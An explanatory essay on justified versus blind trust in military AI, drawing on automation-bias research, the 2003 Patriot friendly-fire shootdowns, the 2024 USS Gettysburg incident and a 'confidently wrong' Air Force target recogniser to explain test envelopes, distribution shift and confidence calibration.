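# Justified and Blind Trust in Military AI, and How Testers Record Where a System Works

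## What separates justified trust from blind trust

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot vehicles in aerial images, track incoming missiles, fly aircraft and draft plans. In most of these uses, a person still decides how much to rely on the system's output. That person's trust is justified if they have evidence that the system works in the conditions at hand, and blind if they rely on it without such evidence or disregard the evidence. Test and evaluation is meant to provide this evidence. Testing gathers data on a system under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria.

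Psychologists and engineers developed much of the vocabulary of trust before military AI existed, for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Evaluators at the US Department of Defense (which now also uses the name Department of War) later adapted it to systems that learn from data.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or acting on a warning. Beliefs about the machine shape the operator's trust, which shapes an intention, which leads to reliance. But an operator may trust a tool and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes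 more effort than it saves. The phrases "justified trust" and "blind trust" blur the distinction between trust and reliance a little, since both describe the act of relying together with the person's grounds for it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon, divides it into three parts in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). A trustworthy system dependably does its intended job well, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The last condition makes human behaviour part of the machine's quality. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at that, so the car is untrustworthy however good its software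 is.

Trustworthiness also depends on the user's goals, the operating environment and the level of risk, as Razin and Alexander (2024) stress in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for testers. Nobody can judge whether a system is trustworthy without specifying these conditions.

People may rely on an unreliable system or leave a reliable one unused. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse."

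Parasuraman and Riley note that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the real event is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a threat is present in one radar sweep out of 1,000, and a warning system is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is a threat. Over 1,000 sweeps, it will sound about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore it has a real reason to, since about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley also describe the "abuse" of automation, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people the remainder. Operators' misuse and disuse often result from these earlier decisions by designers and managers.

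Two experiments for the US Army show how easily the same kind of person can follow a machine's bad advice or reject its good advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes students who looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for three quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. Before the students answered, a computer aid displayed its verdict, "present" or "absent". The students' probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more likely to follow bad advice than to reject good advice. This was true whether the aid was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

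In the companion experiments, the students answered before they saw the aid's verdict. At the end, they had to choose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten random slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 percent chose their own.

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the over-reliance in the first set-up to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary signs. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for people who use the machine's cue as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves. The evidence is indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues say. The two set-ups differed in more than the order of events, since one measured slide-by-slide answers and the other a single wager, and the participants were students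 playing for coupons, not soldiers. Still, the results count against the assumption that people will rely on a machine to the right degree once somebody tells them how accurate it is.

### Matching trust to conditions

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which leads to disuse. Most later writing on military AI borrows these terms, but two less often quoted ideas in the same paper matter more for testing. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, including when a change of context alters what the machine can do.

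Testers show a hypothetical vehicle detector aerial images containing 900 vehicles in clear desert and 100 in snow. It finds 855 of the desert vehicles (95 percent) and 50 of the snow vehicles (50 percent), for an overall score of 90.5 percent. A user who remembers only the overall score will trust the detector slightly too little in the desert and far too much in the snow. That score also depends on how many vehicles appear in each setting. With equal numbers in desert and snow, it would have been 72.5 percent. The test provides no evidence about how well the detector works in cities, because it included no city images.

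If a unit moved from the desert to snowbound mountains, the system's performance would fall from 95 to 50 percent, with no fault in the software and no warning on the screen. To stay calibrated, the user's trust would have to fall too, but a single average doesn't show when it should.

Calibration compares a person's trust with the system's capability, but it doesn't consider why the two match. Somebody with a lucky hunch about how the detector behaves in cities would count as well calibrated. A commander answerable for lives, or an official deciding whether to field the system, also needs grounds for their trust.

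### Why evaluators prefer "justified confidence"

US defence writers now fill this gap with the phrase "justified confidence". It spread largely because of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body that Congress set up. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* (2021), a chapter of its final report, the commission argued that agencies must develop and field AI with justified confidence. It took the term from an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Under the standard, the more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds must be. The same test results could therefore be enough for a detector that suggests images to an analyst but not for one that helps to choose targets.

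Tate objects that the word "trust" obscures whose trust is at stake. Officials speak of testing that "builds trust", but a commander needs enough evidence to authorise use, an operator needs to know when to rely on the system, and Congress needs a reason to fund it. The same evidence will not serve all three. Jane Pinelis, who headed AI assurance at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, likewise said that a warfighter does not need the same evidence as an acquisition official or an ally, DefenseScoop reported in January 2022.

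A company can also raise trust in a product without improving it. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate observes that this may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators. Razin and Alexander write that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, while testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness and try to make them match. Researchers can measure a user's trust, for instance with questionnaires, but a high score is not evidence that the machine works.

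*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), gives a further reason to use the term "justified confidence", which allows for degrees. Aircrews have tended to treat trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter. Once the Air Force's testers had approved an aircraft, squadrons trusted it from the start, because the testers had some 70 years of good work behind them. AI has no such history, and a user's confidence in it will vary with the task, the context and the system's past performance. The study's definition of the term is inconsistent, however. It ties justified confidence to direct evidence from test events, but also describes it as how well a system can justify its decisions. These are different, because a system that explains its decisions fluently may still be wrong half the time in snow.

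The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) summarised the idea in its slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022): "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". The arguments are needed because data have to be interpreted. Tate recommends writing them out as an assurance case, which states claims about a system, the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. The purpose of testing is then to produce that evidence. How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement, and the commission raised the question without giving a number.

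### What testers do, and where learned systems defeat them

Military testing is traditionally divided into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testers help engineers build the system. They test components, software and the assembled product, and check whether it meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testers check whether ordinary users can do their mission with the system. They put representative personnel in conditions as close as possible to expected combat and judge whether the system is effective, suitable and able to survive. In the sequence the National Academies describe for aircraft, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

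Engineers and the programme office use the test findings to fix faults. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation gives independent assessments to the Secretary of Defense, senior acquisition officials and Congress. Operational units receive the results as explicit warnings about the limits of safe performance, classroom instruction on likely failures, and time in simulators. Informing these units matters most for justified trust, because the people in them rely on the system and probably did not see it tested.

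No test programme can try everything, so testers have always had to infer how a system will behave in untested conditions. With a conventional aircraft, they infer from physics. If a wing behaves as the equations predict at two speeds, testers have good reason to expect the equations to hold at the speeds between. Dan Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who led operational testing of the F-35 fighter, described this routine of predicting, testing and validating in his slides *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022). According to Javorsek, it works for a machine like the P-38, a Second World War fighter with separate and predictable subsystems. The problem predates AI, since the routine is already hard to apply to the F-35, whose subsystems interact in ways that engineers cannot easily predict.

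Machine learning makes it much harder to predict how a system will perform in untested conditions. A learned detector gets its behaviour from examples, and engineers have no equations that connect its performance at one point to its performance at the next. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that such systems often change their output chaotically when the input changes slightly, and that without an underlying theory testers cannot safely interpolate between tested points or extrapolate beyond them. For example, a detector that does well in sunshine and in heavy overcast may still fail in broken cloud.

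If testers draw their images from the same kind of scene that the user will face, they can use statistics to estimate how often the detector will succeed there. But the estimate holds only for that kind of scene. It becomes unreliable when the data in use differ from the data in training or testing, which specialists call distribution shift. The National Academies say that AI models in the field are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. Users also cannot rely on the confidence figure that a model attaches to its own answer, since that figure may not match how often the model is right.

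### A record in three parts

If it is unsafe to assume that a system will work in untested conditions because it worked in tested ones, users need to know exactly which conditions were tested. The commission suggested documentation or labels stating the narrow task for which developers had designed and tested a system, and requirements for new testing when someone uses it in a different setting. A good test record also sorts conditions into three groups: those where the system was tested and performed well enough, those where it was tested and did not, and those where it was never tested. The first group is the system's validated envelope.

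Suppose the standard requires the vehicle detector to find 90 percent of vehicles. Clear desert, at 95 percent, is inside the envelope. A user with justified trust relies on the detector there and plans for it to miss one vehicle in 20. Snow, at 50 percent, belongs in the second group, assuming that 100 vehicles are a large enough sample. In snow, the same user searches with other sensors or by eye. The detector's finds may still be worth following up as tips, but an image with no detections is not good evidence that the area has no vehicles.

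Cities go in the third group, where people often mistake a missing test result for a pass. The detector might find 95 percent of vehicles among buildings, or 30 percent. A user whose trust is justified treats its performance there as unknown, relies on other means, and asks for a test. Where time allows, analysts can search the same city images independently and compare their finds with the detector's. Snow also calls for caution, but there the developers have a known fault to fix, while testers still need to measure how the detector performs in cities.

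A commander under pressure may still decide to use the detector in a city. Tate describes the general dilemma as a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and limiting their use to what the evidence supports, and in war the second option can also lead to deaths. A record cannot settle that choice, but it can keep the commander from mistaking a risky decision for a safe one.

Suppose another commander sends the detector into the city without ever looking at the record, and it finds every vehicle that matters. That trust was still blind, because the commander had no evidence for it when relying on the detector, and the good result does not change that. The desert user who encounters the one vehicle in 20 that the detector misses had justified trust and bad luck. Judging the two by their results would reward the commander whose trust was blind.

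When a system happens to work, that can become evidence for trusting it, but only if someone records the conditions and checks the output against what was actually there. This check is difficult for a vehicle detector because missed vehicles leave no mark to inspect. Someone who inspects the marked images will notice a false detection, but a detector that misses half the vehicles in a city can look faultless to a user who sees only what it found.

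## Patriot crews and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is a system of radars, control stations and missile launchers that the US Army first fielded in 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US soldiers relied on its computer to tell missiles from aircraft, and twice the computer's mistakes led to the deaths of friendly aircrew. The computer applied criteria that people had programmed, so its mistakes should have been easier to foresee than those of a detector that had learned from examples. Testers had already seen it misclassify targets, but the crews who fired did not know that.

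### How Patriot chose its targets

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The computer or an operator labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The query is a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The computer also sorts threats by type, such as the tactical ballistic missile or the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery itself.

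In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a soldier has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets set criteria unless a soldier stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile.

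John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered skies where objects are easier to confuse, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles, and its apparent success made the Army confident in it, although analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit.

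### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. On 22 March 2003, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, and the aircrew had checked the switches on the way back. The pilot began to descend shortly before midnight GMT.

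A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the radar screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply, so the track now met every criterion, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

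Programmers had based Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria help a computer catch unfamiliar missiles, but they also match more aircraft.

The board concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. This limited contact may explain the missing codes.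 It also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

According to the board, the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training covered generic threats but neglected threats specific to Iraq and how to recognize false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. How long the crew could have waited is uncertain. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, the board gives a different figure, and neither source explains the difference.

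US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the crew's trust was blind, because they had no evidence of how often that symbol was right when many friendly aircraft were flying, and their training had discouraged them from asking.

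### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that he had named Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

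Central Command's public summary, released after more than 20 months, is briefer and somewhat different. It found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The difference matters to engineers because a computer that mislabels a real aircraft needs better criteria, while a radar that produces false targets from interference needs a different repair. Both faults occurred in that war. In *Patriot H.A.L* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described supposed missiles that did not exist and others that were US aircraft. The computers usually corrected such errors themselves, CBS News reported. On 25 March, a US F-16 pilot mistook the radar of Riggs's battery for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it.

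### Two engagements in eleven

Hawley calculates that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were fratricides, the military's term for attacks on one's own side. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. *Patriot H.A.L* gives a higher count of three friendly targets in 12 uses. Adding the F-16 incident to Hawley's 11 would produce that count, but the F-16 fired on the battery, so the incident doesn't belong in a tally of Patriot's shots.

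Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. If each had been an independent trial, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. Sorting the engagements by how the system classified the target is more useful. It classified ten targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. It classified one as an anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado.

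The percentage also depends on how many enemy missiles there were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its classified report on Patriot. The board found that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, crews faced nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, though dividing its own figures gives about 4,500. With around 60 Patriot units deployed, radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

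Suppose, as an invented example, that Patriot radars made two million observations of friendly aircraft and that one in a million led to a mistaken launch. Alongside nine launches at real missiles, those two mistakes would make up 18 percent of all launches. If Patriot had instead launched at 500 real missiles, the same two mistakes would make up 0.4 percent. The computer would be equally accurate in both wars, but a soldier in the first would have much less reason to believe a missile symbol. Testers who measured only errors per observation would miss this difference, because an error rate of one in a million looks close to perfect.

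### What testers knew and crews did not

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks. Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army's inquiry reports and the board's full report are classified, so outsiders cannot tell under which conditions the testers saw the errors.

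Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated why this knowledge had led to so little change. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, had asked for the study in 2004 because he was troubled by his operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team found that software upgrades had only partly dealt with the misclassification, and that the test findings had not reached operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Testers had assumed that soldiers would catch the computer's mistakes, without testing whether they could. Evaluators often classed problems with human performance as training matters to be fixed later, and most were not fixed.

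The Army had a stronger formal process for correcting faults in equipment than for correcting faults in training. When a test exposed a hardware problem, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. When the problem was in training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible but could not require them to respond. Hawley's team ran into this problem after a test in 2006, but it helps to explain how earlier warnings could also have gone unanswered.

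Crews therefore went to Iraq with little reason to doubt the system. Their units remembered 1991 as a triumph, and the Army had since cut their training and put less experienced people at the controls. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley thinks the crews showed automation bias, but he holds the developers, trainers and commanders mostly responsible because their earlier decisions had produced it.

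Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and *Patriot Wars* is partly about how events proved him right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system, and both listed this among the causes or shortfalls.

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. A soldier who approves every recommendation delays the system without exercising any judgement. Hawley also doubts that he knows what adequate training for this job would be, because people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. Vane described the task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." If Hawley's doubt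 is justified, more training will help but cannot make the operator a dependable safeguard.

Later evidence gives some support to this doubt. In 2006, the Army tested new software intended to fix the problems seen in Iraq, along with an enlarged battalion command post. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crew was poorly prepared, so nobody could tell which failures were the machine's and which were the crew's. The request to release the software to units still mostly ignored the human problems the test had exposed.

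The Army made changes, including a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Instructors began to use scenarios like those of 2003 and to teach trainees to question the computer's labels. Yet the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that Patriot demanded more expertise than Army training provided, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents kept happening in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

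### The case for firing quickly

The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow, but they had short ranges, and crews were trying to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were predicted to land.

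Holding fire can also be deadly. If the track on 22 March had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for it to change course might have died. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to face. Hawley himself accepts that operators could not keep up with a large salvo if they had to approve every shot.

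These arguments justify speed against ballistic missiles better than against supposed anti-radiation missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so nearly any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. If Patriot could not tell a plane from a missile, he said, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Stricter rules for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado's crew, but they would not have saved White, because the system fired at what it had labelled a ballistic missile.

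### Patriot and Aegis

If the Army's doctrine and training were mainly to blame, a similar system should do better under different doctrine and training. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Like Patriot, Aegis can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets to a human, or fire by itself unless somebody intervenes. But the Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

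The Navy's approach has failed differently. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending. They conclude that organisations can push their people towards or away from relying on a machine, and that neither policy prevents every accident.

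The comparison shows that doctrine influences how people err, but it cannot show that the Army's doctrine caused the deaths in 2003. Ships and land batteries work in different surroundings, and a handful of accidents over several decades is too few to calculate usable rates. The Navy's guidance was also closer to the Army's than it first appears. Under the same manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come. A crew following that instruction on 22 March 2003 might well have fired at the Tornado.

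On 22 December 2024, a month after the study appeared, another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* during Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently for some time and that the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and a data link were working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They also found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too heavily on the ship's technology,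 according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

The Navy's investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they found unreasonable given the information available. They also faulted training, because the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. But the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Although the Navy favoured human judgement, it had left its sailors unaware of a fault in the equipment they relied on to make decisions.

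Doctrine and training made Patriot crews less likely to question a wrong label in 2003. The wrong labels themselves came from broad criteria and a broken IFF in one case, and apparently from radar interference in the other. On both the Kuwaiti border and the Red Sea, people treated a missing friendly signal as information about the aircraft when an equipment fault had caused it. More sceptical crews might have checked, but they would have needed a working way to do so in the minute or less they had.

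## The Air Force target recogniser that was confident and wrong

The symbol on a Patriot crew's screen came without any estimate of how likely it was to be right. Many learned recognisers show such an estimate, called the model's confidence, beside each label. In December 2021, an Air Force general described a test in which this number was badly wrong, though it can look like the evidence the Patriot crews lacked.

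### What the general said

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an experimental target-recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program did well at first, when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data".

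The public record of this test is one officer's remarks rather than a test report. Simpson did not name the program or give the number of images. His 25 percent figure could be the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its reports that were right. His 90 percent figure could be an average probability or the share of answers given with high confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the program perform worse. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described only a test.

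The test succeeded in one respect, because somebody compared the program's confidence with its results before a unit had to depend on it. The comparison showed that the program gave wrong labels and that its confidence did not fall when its accuracy did. Simpson found the second failure more worrying. A program that is right a quarter of the time and shows a confidence of 25 percent is a poor tool, but its operator can see that its labels are unreliable.

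### Why the labels were wrong

Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting its internal settings until it labels a set of example images correctly. When it is then used on very different images, a change called distribution shift, that training does little to determine its answers. For example, a missile on its launcher has a long profile and visible wheels from the side, but from overhead it is a narrow rectangle that could be a lorry. If every training image shows the side view, the recogniser's answer may depend on the wheels, which are hidden from overhead.

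Makers of driverless cars address this problem by collecting more varied examples, which is harder for armed forces. Pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every side than Chinese or Russian missiles, according to Defense One, and armed forces often have many images of one kind and very few of any other.

Radar engineers built tests around this problem in the 1990s. Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path, so it works at night and through cloud. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) explains why these pictures are very sensitive to viewpoint. A vehicle's outline changes as it turns, just as it does in a photograph. Echoes from neighbouring surfaces also interfere with one another, which covers the picture in bright and dark specks that rearrange when the radar beam shifts by a few degrees.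 The vehicle's shape also changes when soldiers turn the turret, open hatches or attach fuel drums.

The best-known test data come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its staff imaged military vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Under "standard operating conditions", engineers train a recogniser on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test it on images taken from 15 degrees, which is almost the same view. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes harder "extended" conditions meant to resemble a battlefield. These include steeper angles, moved parts, added equipment, partly hidden vehicles and different versions of the same vehicle.

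Researchers have run recognisers on these data ever since. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) averaged the published results in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*.

| Test | Vehicle types | Training angle | Test angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, several versions of two vehicles | 10 | 17° | 15° | 96.5% |
| Standard, one version of each vehicle | 10 | 17° | 15° | 99.1% |
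| Extended | 3 | 17° | 30° | 98.15% |
| Extended | 3 | 17° | 45° | 76.32% |

Average accuracy barely fell between 17 and 30 degrees, but it dropped by more than 20 points between 30 and 45 degrees, even though the recognisers had only three vehicles to choose from. A tester who stopped at 30 degrees would have seen no sign of the drop. Results at 45 degrees also varied widely by method, with the best scoring 91.72 percent and the worst 36.32 percent, barely better than guessing among three vehicles.

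Even the standard scores are less impressive than they look. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each MSTAR picture, vehicle included, and trained a modern network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Each vehicle has similar ground around it in the training and test pictures, so a network can score well by recognising the ground.

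Shaya repeated the exercise on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicles. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8 percent on those scenes and 22.8 percent on three cluttered ones. Blanking out everything but the vehicle raised its score on the cluttered scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

Shaya also measured how much accuracy falls when the viewing angle changes. Networks that scored 83 to 89 percent at the single angle they were trained on averaged about 57 percent when tested 15 degrees away from it, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The 26 percent is close to Simpson's figure, but the match proves little because Shaya's networks chose among 40 vehicles and nobody has said what options the Air Force's program had to choose among. When Shaya kept the total number of training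 images fixed, spreading them over more angles did not help.

Another of Shaya's experiments applies more directly to military use, because a recogniser's training library usually covers most vehicles from most angles but has a few gaps. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicles at both 15 and 60 degrees and on ten others at 15 degrees only, then tested them at 60. The networks correctly named the 30 vehicles 68.6 percent of the time and the other ten only 9 percent of the time. They labelled 89.5 percent of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30. A user who checked only fully covered vehicles would conclude that the recogniser coped with steep angles, then misidentify nearly every vehicle that the library lacked at those angles.

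### Why the confidence stayed high

Lower accuracy need not mislead anyone if confidence falls too. Often it doesn't, partly because of how confidence is usually computed. A recogniser gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "missile" scores 3.2 and "no missile" scores 1.0, the probability of "missile" is e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0), or 0.90. The result depends only on the difference between the scores. The formula has no term for how much the new image differs from the training images, so a strange image can produce 0.90 as easily as a familiar one. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force's program computed its confidence, but this method is very common.

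Confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers to which a model gives probability p, a share p are right. The standard measure of departure from this is expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort N answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin i, which holds nᵢ answers, they compare the share that were right, aᵢ, with the average stated confidence, cᵢ:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

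Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.9 each and gets 250 right, which roughly matches Simpson's numbers. All the answers fall into one bin, so the error is (1,000 / 1,000) × |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. An operator who acts on every report expects 100 errors but gets 750. Acting only on reports with a confidence above 0.85 would not help, because all 750 errors have a confidence of 0.9.

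A low ECE can also mislead if testers compute it over mixed conditions. A recogniser could have the same record as the vehicle detector in the earlier example, with 855 right out of 900 in the desert and 50 out of 100 in snow. If its confidence is 0.905 every time, its ECE is zero, because 905 of its 1,000 answers are right, but its confidence in snow is about 40 percentage points too high.

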